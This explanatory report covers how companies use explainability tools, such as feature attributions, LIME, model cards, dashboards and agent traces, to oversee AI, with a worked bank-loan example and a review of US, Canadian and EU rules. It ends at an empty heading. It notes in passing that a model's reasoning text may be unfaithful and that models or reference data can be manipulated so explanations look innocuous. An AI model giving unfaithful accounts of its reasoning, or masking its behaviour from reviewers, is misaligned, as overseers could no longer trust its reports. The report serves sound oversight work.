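# Explainability tools in corporate oversight of AI: adoption, use and effects on decisions

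## What explainability tools are and who uses them to oversee AI in a company

An explainability tool is software or documentation meant to show people why an AI system produces its outputs. Companies use these tools with AI systems that score, sort, predict or write. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes: winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, improving the model, and helping people learn about their business or the world. Internal oversight means the checks that a company's own staff and directors make on the AI it runs. It depends mostly on exposing faulty reasoning and improving the model, and a tool can win acceptance for a system without catching any errors.

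Explanation components date back to the early years of applied AI. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, used rules written by people, so it could list those behind a diagnosis. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski argued that people should be able to read the results of machine learning in ordinary language. By the 1990s researchers were trying to explain neural networks, which learn from data and have no human-written rules to list. The name "explainable AI" came later, from a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

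### A flagged loan application

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a loan applicant will default, and a loan officer must review every application that scores above 8%. A nurse with a steady salary scores 11%. Beside the score, the officer's screen lists the inputs that raised it most: two months with the current employer, a recent change of address, and two other credit applications. The officer phones the nurse and learns that her hospital merged with another in the spring. Her job stayed the same, but the name on her payslips changed, and the bank's software treated this as a new employer. The officer overrides the flag and approves the loan.

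That settles one application, but the bank's validators, who check models independently of the people who built them, need to know whether the employment field distorts other people's scores too. The nurse's list covers only that application, so they look at which inputs drive scores across all applications, find time with employer near the top, and test the scores of people whose employers merged or changed name. If the fault is common, they can ask the developers to repair the field, or ask the bank to stop relying on the score for those applicants in the meantime.

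Each quarter, the board's risk committee gets a few pages on what the model is for, how its predictions compare with actual defaults, how often loan officers override it and which of the validators' findings remain open. The committee decides whether the bank should keep using the model on these terms, without hearing about the nurse's case.

Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. At one bank, a model marked mortgage applications with traffic-light colours for the middle-office employees who worked on them. The bank deliberately withheld the detailed reasons from those employees to prevent gaming of the system. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula with about ten variables, so technical difficulty does not explain the choice.

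### The families of tool

The most direct way to explain a model is to build an interpretable one, which is simple enough for a person to work through its calculation. It may be a short scorecard that adds and subtracts points, or a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of if-then questions. On a scorecard, the loan officer would find a line such as "under 12 months with employer: minus 25 points" and could redo the sum. Interpretability is a matter of degree. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, cites a theory that people can take in only about seven rules or branching points. Most loan officers would be unable to follow a tree with hundreds of branches.

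More complex models often predict better, and developers explain their outputs with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the remedy for one opaque algorithm is a second algorithm. The second algorithm can also make mistakes, and its explanations may then lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what drove the model's output. In their example of an unfaithful explanation, a credit decision is attributed to "employment stability", which the model does not use.

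A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. A loan officer might see one as a list on a screen. SHAP and LIME are two widely used methods for producing feature attributions. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, while LIME makes small changes to the applicant's data and fits a simpler model to the resulting predictions.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. The nurse's might be that she would have scored below 8% with 14 months at her current employer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote one for a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have been approved on £45,000. Such explanations are easy to read and give a reviewer something to check. But one decision usually has several counterfactuals, and whoever chooses among them influences what the reader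 notices. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that discloses the changes in income, job tenure and loan size that would have led to approval, but not that a change of gender would also have done so.

Documentation explains a system without running any method on it. A model card, for instance, is a short document that records a model's purpose, training data, test results and the uses its developers advise against. If the bank's model card had stated that the software infers a change of employer from the name on a payslip, a careful validator might have noticed the problem before launch. Kuiper and colleagues distinguish process transparency, which is openness about how people develop and use a system, from model transparency, which is a person's ability to understand the model itself. A company can therefore have full documentation for a model that nobody understands.

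Monitoring dashboards track a system after release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts this work into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether its infrastructure provides consistent service, how it works for the people who deal with it, security, compliance, and large-scale effects on society. At the invented bank, a dashboard would show a jump in applicants with under three months' employment just after the hospital merger, but not why it happened. Dashboards are therefore a borderline case of an explainability tool, although they may prompt someone to open an explanation.

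Systems built on language models provide two further kinds of material, reasoning text and traces. Reasoning text is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. A trace is a log of the steps, tool calls and sources in an AI agent's run. An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes logging software that records the functions the agent runs, with their inputs, results and timing; the agent's exchanges with the language model, including any reasoning text; and its contacts with databases, files and web services.

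If the bank had an agent draft its credit memos, the trace of the nurse's memo might show that the agent looked up her employer once, got the merged hospital's name, and passed "new job since March" into the draft. A reviewer could then see where the mistake came in. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a five-agent system whose developers use traces to connect a wrong answer to the routing decision, tool call or model call behind it. Each agent keeps its own log, so following a single request means joining several logs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, lists compliance audits and incident analysis as further uses of these records. Traces and reasoning texts need to be treated as separate kinds of evidence, because a trace records what the software did, while a reasoning text is the model's own account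 and may not be faithful.

### One output or the whole model

The loan officer's list is a local explanation, which covers a single output. The validators' ranking of inputs across all applications is a global explanation, which describes the model's general behaviour. Banks need both, according to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), because they have to account for the scoring model in general and for any single credit decision.

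Local explanations can be combined into a global one. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, trained a model on data from 6 million UK mortgages to predict default. They worked out what drove thousands of individual predictions, averaged the results, and found that the age of the mortgage was the most important driver overall. Such an average can hide a fault that affects few people. If 1 applicant in 50 has a false employment date, the average hardly moves, even if the model's predictions for those applicants are badly wrong. A local explanation has the opposite weakness, because the officer who reads the nurse's list learns nothing about how many other applicants share her problem.

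Jung and Bracke also describe a question that neither kind answers well, which is how a model will behave in conditions absent from its data, such as an interest rate of 10%. An analyst can extend the line of a straight-line model, but a complex model may have no line to extend, so the analyst has to test it under those conditions. Directors who approve a model for the coming years are implicitly asking this question.

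### Two levels of decision

People in a company use explanations to make decisions about single cases and about the system as a whole. In a single case, a reviewer accepts or overrides the system's output. Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. For the system as a whole, someone decides whether to release, limit, change or withdraw it. A loan officer has perhaps ten minutes to decide on one applicant, while validators may have weeks to reach conclusions that affect every future applicant.

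Reviewers such as loan officers, claims handlers or doctors make case decisions. System decisions involve more people. Developers build and repair the model, and validators judge how reliable it is and where its limits lie. If performance slips, the bank may consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US banking agencies issued in April 2026. Internal auditors check whether the company manages its models rigorously and whether staff follow the policies, generally without repeating the validators' work.

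Senior managers and directors sit above them. In *SS1/23* (2023), the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to make a specific senior manager responsible for the whole model risk management framework, and to report to the board's audit committee on how well it works for financial reporting. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that many supervisors also expect the board and senior management to understand models well enough to challenge them. That is difficult for a director who gets only a few pages a quarter. *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2021) suggests, more modestly, that an executive board needs to know how the model works and which inputs affect its results most.

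The two levels connect only if someone passes information between them. When the loan officer overrides the nurse's flag and moves on to the next file, the bank has corrected one output but not the fault that produced it, so the next nurse from the merged hospital gets the same flag. The override can help her only if the officer records the reason and a validator reads it and notices that other officers have recorded similar ones.

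### From having a tool to correcting a fault

Adoption, use and oversight outcomes are easy to confuse. Adoption means that a company has bought, built or mandated a tool. Use means that someone consults the tool's output while making a decision that the output could change. An oversight outcome is a measurable result, such as errors caught, wrong overrides avoided or a faulty system corrected. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and two colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 16 people in or close to journalism, law, medicine and the public sector, makes a similar distinction for AI tools in general. It separates an organisation's choice to procure a tool from a professional's choice to consult it, and both from the rate at which professionals replace their own judgement with its output. Using an AI tool also doesn't guarantee using its explanations, since a loan officer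 may consult the score every day and never open the explanation panel beside it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found a gap between adoption and use in industry too, with toolkits and documentation spreading while few of them fitted day-to-day work.

Adopting an explainability tool leads to a corrected fault only if five conditions are met in turn. First, the tool has to exist. Second, someone has to open the explanation, which takes time that *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues employers must set aside within ordinary work. Third, the explanation has to reveal the fault. Fourth, the person has to recognise it as a fault, which in the nurse's case took a phone call as well as a list. Fifth, the person needs the authority and a motive to act.

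In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that people can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, control their own attention and actions, and intend to reduce the risk. Explainability tools can help with knowledge, but they do little for someone whose manager routinely reverses their overrides or who is too tired to concentrate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the same four conditions. It argues that intention depends partly on job design, because people with satisfying work are more likely to want to do it well.

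A hypothetical example shows how quickly faults drop out of the oversight process. Suppose a company has the tool and a system that produces 100 faulty outputs.

| Step | Success rate | Faults still on the way to correction |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exists | (given) | 100 |
| Someone opens the explanation | 50% | 50 |
| The explanation reveals the fault | 40% | 20 |
| The person recognises the fault | 50% | 10 |
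| The person has the authority and motive to act | 50% | 5 |

Five in every 100 faults lead to a correction, even though each step succeeds at least 40% of the time. Requiring staff to open every explanation would raise that number to 10, if people who are required to read the explanations do so as carefully as people who choose to.

Multiplying the rates works only if each rate counts just the cases that got through the earlier steps, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose researchers measured the first two rates separately, and found that staff open the explanation for 50 of the 100 faults and that the explanation would reveal 40 of the 100. If staff open explanations mainly when a case looks odd, and the odd-looking cases are the ones where the fault shows, all 40 could get through both steps, and the company would correct 10. If staff open only the explanations that reveal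 nothing, the company would correct none. The last step can also affect the earlier ones, since a loan officer who has seen several overrides reversed has less reason to open the next explanation.

The tool also doesn't deserve credit for all five corrections, because the officer might have phoned the nurse anyway after noticing a steady salary and an odd score. To measure what the tool adds, a researcher has to compare the same oversight with and without it, and count the correct flags that officers overrode because an explanation misled them.

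## Why explanations are expected to improve oversight, and what regulators ask for

Managers and directors answer for AI systems whose workings they cannot see. The argument for explainability tools is that explanations will supply some of the missing knowledge, so these people will notice and challenge more of the bad outputs. Banking regulators were already reasoning this way in 2001. That year the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, wrote that a "black box" that bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the credit ratings it produces. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote the passage in their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors.

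### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that managers and directors are accountable for their company's models rests on rules, so no experiment could refute it. Some banks and insurers use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. International standards make their boards and senior managers ultimately responsible for understanding the consequences and limits of the models' outputs.

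Whether these people can inspect a model depends partly on its size and who owns it. A director could probably follow the Dutch bank's ten-variable mortgage model in an afternoon, but nobody could do the same with GPT-3, an early large language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 UK survey in which half of the financial firms only partially understood the AI they used, because they relied on models from other companies.

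The claim that explanations narrow this gap is also empirical. It holds only if the explanation is faithful and the reader draws the right conclusion from it. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, has pointed out that people cannot critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. That is a good reason to want understanding, but an explainability tool may not provide it. Small changes in the input can produce very different explanations, and researchers have no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct.

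The case for explanations depends mostly on the claim that better-informed people challenge bad outputs. They have to challenge bad outputs more readily than good ones, because being more suspicious of every output can make decisions worse. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 scores, of which 10 are wrong. Without explanations, she overrides 4 of the wrong scores and 5 of the 90 right ones, so 89 decisions are correct. Explanations make her more critical, so she overrides 6 of the wrong scores and 20 of the right ones. She catches more errors, but only 76 decisions are correct. Explanations could also reassure her, so that she overrides fewer scores, both right and wrong.

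A challenge must then lead to a correction. Whether it does is also an empirical question, since a validator may fully understand a fault and still fail to persuade the head of lending to correct it.

Companies have a problem because they are responsible for AI systems that are opaque. Whether explainability tools solve it depends on what the explanations convey and what people do after reading them, so the problem alone is not evidence that the tools work.

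### Whether oversight can do without explanations

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked 30 AI experts to respond to the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems". About 23 of them (77%) disagreed or strongly disagreed, according to the panel article *AI Explainability*, republished by Data Privacy Brasil.

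Many of them worried that people would rubber-stamp AI decisions. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank argued that people who can't see how a system reaches its conclusions stop checking its decisions critically and merely approve them. Ben Dias of the airline group IAG thought that explanations help users spot outliers and errors. But Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said that explanations are sometimes impossible, and that companies must then rely on strong oversight and subject expertise. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy", arguing that AI systems now rival the human brain in complexity.

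The vote is weaker support for explainability tools than it looks. The panellists considered whether oversight can replace explanations. Someone who thinks oversight needs explanations may still doubt that they are enough to make it work. The vote also recorded opinions rather than how many errors overseers caught.

One of the article's more practical recommendations is to compare how often staff reject a system's outputs in real use with how often they did so in testing. If loan officers rejected 8% of scores in a trial and a year later reject 1%, they may have stopped checking, or the later cases may be easier. The article also warns companies against "explainability theater" and against a false sense of control where practical limits make explanations poor.

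### The United States

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued SR 26-2, guidance that replaced SR 11-7 from April 2011. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 11-7 dealt with explainability only by implication. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it provided that business units should be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs do not seem to make sense. It also allowed for vendors that keep their models secret. A bank using such a model might rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output responds).

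SR 26-2 keeps the older guidance's idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. These experts need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made, but an explainability tool helps only with the knowledge.

Under SR 26-2, validators assess whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor whether it keeps performing as conditions change. The agencies mention interpretability once, when discussing design. They suggest that for some models, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the models' underlying theory. A bank could therefore follow the guidance without any explainability tool, provided its validators had other ways to test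 the model.

The guidance is also not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, but they can still act if poor model risk management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider these systems novel and fast-changing. At the bank in the example, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that drafts credit memos. The agencies leave the bank to choose controls for that agent through its own risk management.

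### Canada

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) places much more emphasis on explainability. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI, with no exception for generative systems. During the consultation, companies asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added it for every stage of a model's life.

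When a company plans an AI model, the model's owner should consider how explainable it needs to be, and what other controls could be used if it is a black box. The company then sets explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. Independent reviewers may check whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. At deployment, staff should pass explanatory outputs to the appropriate people.

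At the bank, this could mean showing the loan officer a list of inputs and giving the validators a ranking of inputs. OSFI does not ask whether the loan officer reads the list or makes better decisions with it.

OSFI also lets a company approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them, or if the people responsible justify using it anyway. It names excessive overrides as one possible reason to retire a model. That gives a bank a reason to count its loan officers' overrides and send the figures to people who can change the system, a connection that was missing in the nurse's case.

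### The European Union

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. Its main rules on explanation and oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, describe any features that help to explain its output. The article does not name a method, so a provider might comply with, for example, a short scorecard or a feature attribution.

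Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, though awareness does not always prevent it.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This comes close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but those also include an intention to reduce risk, which an employer cannot simply assign. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules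 in EU financial services law, so banking supervisors will largely decide what monitoring involves for banks.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law will apply from 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, law firm bulletin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The delay covers all three articles because it applies to all of sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

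According to the preamble to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance became more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. The law also weakens a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 keeps its stricter wording on competent overseers for high-risk systems.

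Companies also owe explanations to customers. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them, and the Act also gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe similar policies in finance, under which firms give customers a simple account of how AI contributed to a decision and a way to complain. Companies tend to hold a model to a higher internal standard of explainability when they must explain its decisions to outsiders. But an explanation that tells a customer what to change or dispute may not show a validator how the model treats everyone, so a tool that a bank buys to write refusal letters may be of little use to its validators.

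### Why strict rules could exclude complex models

Rules for financial models commonly assume that someone can explain how a model reached its result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that enforcing this strictly would exclude many complex models. In a deep neural network, thousands of parameters interact, so no one can conclusively attribute an output to particular combinations of inputs. Post-hoc explanations only partly solve this problem, because they may misrepresent the model. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates already bars firms from treating a vendor's model as fit for purpose if they do not fully understand it.

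Risk ratings make the problem worse because supervisors expect firms to apply more demanding checks to riskier models, and firms have to count both complexity and the importance of the use when they rate the risk. A neural network used to decide mortgage applications would probably get a high rating and face the most intensive requirements. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it "somewhat ironic" that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

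A demand for sensible explanations can also count against a correct model. Banks that calculate capital with internal models must show that the results are "plausible and intuitive". Two Dutch authorities have noted that AI sometimes gives an unintuitive result that is a better estimate of credit exposure than the traditional model's. A validator who rejected every result that seemed odd would lose some of the improvement the bank wanted from the model.

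The argument for relaxing the rules depends on complex models predicting better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge a contrary view from OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models may not always be more accurate. They therefore suggest that developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under various conditions. If the scorecard predicts as well, the bank can use it and keep explainability without losing accuracy.

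They propose a limited waiver for complex models. A firm could use one that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. The regulator would consider how risky the use is and ask for safeguards in return. These might include frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, closer monitoring, better control of data, and circuit breakers that halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. For important uses, the firm should be ready to stop using the model quickly if a flaw appears.

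Models that set a bank's own capital requirement need more caution, because an error can leave the bank with too little capital to absorb losses. The proposal for these models is to allow complex AI only for certain kinds of risk, or to impose a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can lower its requirement. The international Basel III rules set the floor at 72.5%, so if the standard formulas required £100 million of capital, the bank would have to hold at least £72.5 million whatever its models calculated. A higher floor for complex AI would limit the damage from a bad model even if nobody understood how the model worked.

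The waiver is doubtful where it relies on human oversight. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list oversight among the measures that could compensate for weak explanations, but most of the MIT Sloan and BCG panel thought that overseers need explanations to do their work. A loan officer who doesn't know why the nurse scored 11% can still check the nurse's payslips, but has to guess which part of the file to look at. Stability tests, circuit breakers and output floors do not have this weakness.

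### A tool, its use or a result

The texts differ in whether they ask for an explainability tool, for someone to use it, or for a better oversight outcome.

| Text | Tool | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (not binding) | Optional; interpretability measures are one way to validate | Recommends expert challenge, with or without explanations | Experts should bring about changes where a model needs them; no target |
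| Guideline E-23 | Asks each company to set explainability requirements | Explanations should reach the right people; nothing on consulting them | Asks that people understand and manage model risk; no measure of errors caught |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Requires interpretable output and instructions | Only makes it possible | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mentions the interpretation tools available | Overseers must be able to interpret and override | Aims to reduce risks; no measure |
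| AI Act, Article 26 | Requires companies to keep logs | Requires competent overseers and monitoring | Requires companies to suspend a system that appears to present a risk |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues (a proposal) | Yes, with limited waivers | Human oversight may make up for weak explanations | Clearly better model performance in return for a waiver |

None of these texts requires a company to measure how many faulty outputs its reviewers catch. Two banks could have the same scoring model, the same explanation panel and equally well-trained loan officers with the authority to override scores. If the officers caught 5 of every 100 faulty scores at one bank and 50 at the other, both banks could still satisfy the provisions on explanation and oversight. Comparing predictions with real outcomes under SR 26-2 would show how accurate each bank's model is, but not how much its officers improve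 the decisions.

Regulators have a reason to write rules this way, since an inspector can quickly check whether a tool exists and who has received training, while counting missed errors requires knowing the right answer in each case. Financial supervisors come closest to requiring a tool outright in a 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. The paper suggests that insurers could make deploying a complex system conditional on a tool such as SHAP or LIME, as long as they recognise its limits.

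### Objections and replies

Requiring human oversight of an algorithm can make it easier to adopt a faulty one. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. He reads the evidence as showing that explanations do not solve this problem. Yet the policies give agencies a justification for adopting faulty or controversial algorithms, and let agencies and vendors escape accountability for the resulting harm. Similarly, a company's board could approve a model it would otherwise have sent back because it hears that a trained officer reviews every flagged application with an explanation on the screen. OSFI's allowance for compensating measures would permit this if the company counted human review as such a measure without checking that it works.

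Green wrote about governments, and his objections are somewhat weaker for companies. A bank's validators, for example, may have the power to block a model, so oversight does not depend on the loan officer alone. Part of Green's remedy also suits companies. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before they adopt it. A bank could test its oversight by giving loan officers old applications with known outcomes, some with explanations and some without. Green also wants democratic review of the justification, but companies have no real equivalent, because boards answer to shareholders and supervisors look after the financial system, and neither represents the people the model scores.

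Explanations can also mislead the people they are supposed to inform. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article in the trade publication iStart, describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real submissions to a social impact challenge. AI recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. When the researchers added a written explanation, the evaluators followed the AI's advice more often, but their decisions were no better, and they became less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

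Supporters of explanations can reply that this was only one kind of explanation, a fluent paragraph in favor of the recommendation, and that a loan officer could verify a list of inputs such as "two months with the current employer". The MIT Sloan and BCG article recommends that systems produce evidence against a result as well as for it, which might also help. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case for general explainability requirements. If some explanations help and others do harm, a rule that accepts any kind will let companies buy the harmful kind, which may also be more pleasant to read.

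The last objection is that companies should test their models and worry less about explaining them. People rely on many things they cannot explain because those things have worked well in tests. SR 26-2 also puts more emphasis on results than on explanation, devoting a full part of validation to outcomes and half a sentence to interpretability. The proposal to grant waivers to complex models that perform well has the same emphasis.

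Testing works best when validators know which cases to test. Suppose the bank has lent to 10,000 people, about 4% of whom default, and 200 of them have a false employment date like the nurse's. The false date raises their predicted risk from 4% to 11%, so the model predicts 14 defaults too many. Chance alone could easily move the total of about 400 defaults by 20, so validators who compared total predictions with total defaults would miss the fault. If they tested the 200 borrowers separately, they would find about 8 defaults where the model predicted 22, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But they would first have to think of testing borrowers whose employers merged, and the explanation of the nurse's score suggests that test.

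Tests also need a right answer to compare with. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Singapore's monetary authority has found that a reliable right answer may be hard to find for some newer uses of generative AI. For example, a credit memo can be wrong in many ways, and there may be no correct version to check it against.

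## How feature attributions and counterfactuals are computed, and how accurate they are

The bank in the example could trace the payslip fault because "two months with the current employer" appeared on the nurse's list. Software calculates such lists. Whoever sets it up makes choices that can change which input comes first, and the loan officer sees only the resulting list.

### Shapley values

SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the gap between one applicant's prediction and an average prediction. The share of input *i* is

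$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs. *S* is any group of inputs, possibly empty, that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in it. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others take their values from a reference group of people. The expression in square brackets is the change in the average prediction from adding *i* to *S*.

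The fraction weights each change by the chance that exactly the inputs in *S* would come before *i* if the software revealed the inputs one at a time in random order. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, the number of ways to order three things. The large sigma adds up the weighted changes for every possible *S*.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt, and predicts a 30% risk of default for one applicant. The average prediction for all applicants is 10%. With the applicant's income and other people's debts, the average prediction is 18%. With the applicant's debt and other people's incomes, it is 14%. Income adds 8 points if it comes first (from 10% to 18%) and 16 points if it comes after debt (from 14% to 30%), so its share is the average of the two, 12 points. Debt adds 4 points if it comes first and 12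 if it comes after income, so its share is 8 points. The two shares sum to the 20-point gap between the applicant's predicted risk and the average for all applicants.

Now suppose the bank compares the same applicant with low-income applicants only, whose debts vary as much as everyone else's.

| | All applicants | Low-income applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 10% | 16% |
| With this applicant's income | 18% | 18% |
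| With this applicant's debt | 14% | 26% |
| With both | 30% | 30% |
| Income's share of the gap | 12 points | 3 points |
| Debt's share of the gap | 8 points | 11 points |

The average prediction is 10% for all applicants and 16% for low-income applicants. When the same model's prediction for the same applicant is compared with the low-income average instead of the overall average, the applicant's low income explains little of the gap, and debt becomes the main reason.

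A manager who has to approve the refusal will probably check the payslips if the screen gives low income as the main reason, and the credit report if it gives debt. Both lists are correct, but the first compares this applicant with applicants in general, and the second with people on similar pay. A manager who doesn't know the reference group can't tell what the main reason means. People can also deliberately make an explanation look innocuous by manipulating the model or the reference data.

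Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same reversal in a more realistic setting. They simulated credit records, so they knew every applicant's true risk, and compared declined applicants with people who had narrowly passed. One declined applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the credit available on credit cards and similar accounts. The overdue account explained the whole gap between this applicant and a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, and credit use explained none of it. Credit use became the main reason when the applicant was compared only with the narrow passes that the model treated as most similar, all of whom also had overdue accounts.

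Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large. But switching between the two comparisons changed the main reason for 32% of the simulated refusals, while replacing the model's predictions with the true risks changed it for only about 7%. US rules on explaining credit refusals describe comparisons with applicants who narrowly passed and with all applicants, so a lender has to choose between them.

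The choice of group matters less when the candidate groups have similar distributions. *RelShap* (2026) describes the effect of switching between a model's training data and the full dataset as negligible in that case.

SHAP scores also depend on how the method handles correlated inputs. High earners tend to have larger debts, so combining one person's income with another's debt can produce unrealistic applicants. Some versions of SHAP draw only debts that are plausible for the income, which gives different scores. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between methods to this treatment of correlated inputs and to the way each method divides the effects of inputs that act together. The format of the data can also change how inputs rank. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of a 30-year-old whose exact age ranks first because it is unusually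 low for the dataset. Grouping ages into bands puts this person in the typical "under 50" band, and education then ranks above age.

Calculating the scores exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Ten inputs form 1,024 possible groups, 30 form more than a billion, and each group requires many runs of the model. Faster exact methods exist for tree-based models. For most other models, SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of groups and a sample of reference people, often 100, so repeating the calculation can produce different scores.

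### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works in five steps:

1. The software makes several thousand altered copies of the applicant's data, with different incomes, debts and so on.
2. It runs the bank's model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant.
4. It fits a straight-line formula to the weighted predictions, usually with only a few inputs.
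5. It lists the inputs with the largest coefficients in that formula.

The user can adjust the number of copies, how the software alters them, and the number of inputs in the formula. The most troublesome setting is the kernel width, which sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less like the applicant.

Suppose the bank's model adds the same 7 points of risk for anyone with under 14 months at their employer. A narrow kernel gives nearly all the weight to copies of the nurse's record that are within a few months of the nurse's actual two months at the employer. The model adds 7 points to all of them, so time with employer gets almost no credit. A wide kernel also counts copies with five or ten years, and time with employer may rank as the most important feature. The narrow kernel describes the model more accurately close to the nurse's record, but it would have hidden the fault.

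*Green LIME* (2025) explains why users struggle to choose the kernel width. A model with many bends needs a narrow kernel, but people use LIME because they don't know the model's shape. Jumps like the one at 14 months are common in tabular data with categories, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) questions what a straight-line approximation means there.

LIME also draws new random copies on each run, so the list can change unless the user sets the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. Setting the seed makes the list repeatable but no more accurate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes several attempted fixes, including OptiLIME, which searches for a kernel width that balances good fit against stability, and DLIME, which replaces the random copies with clusters of similar cases so every run gives the same answer.

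### Counterfactual search

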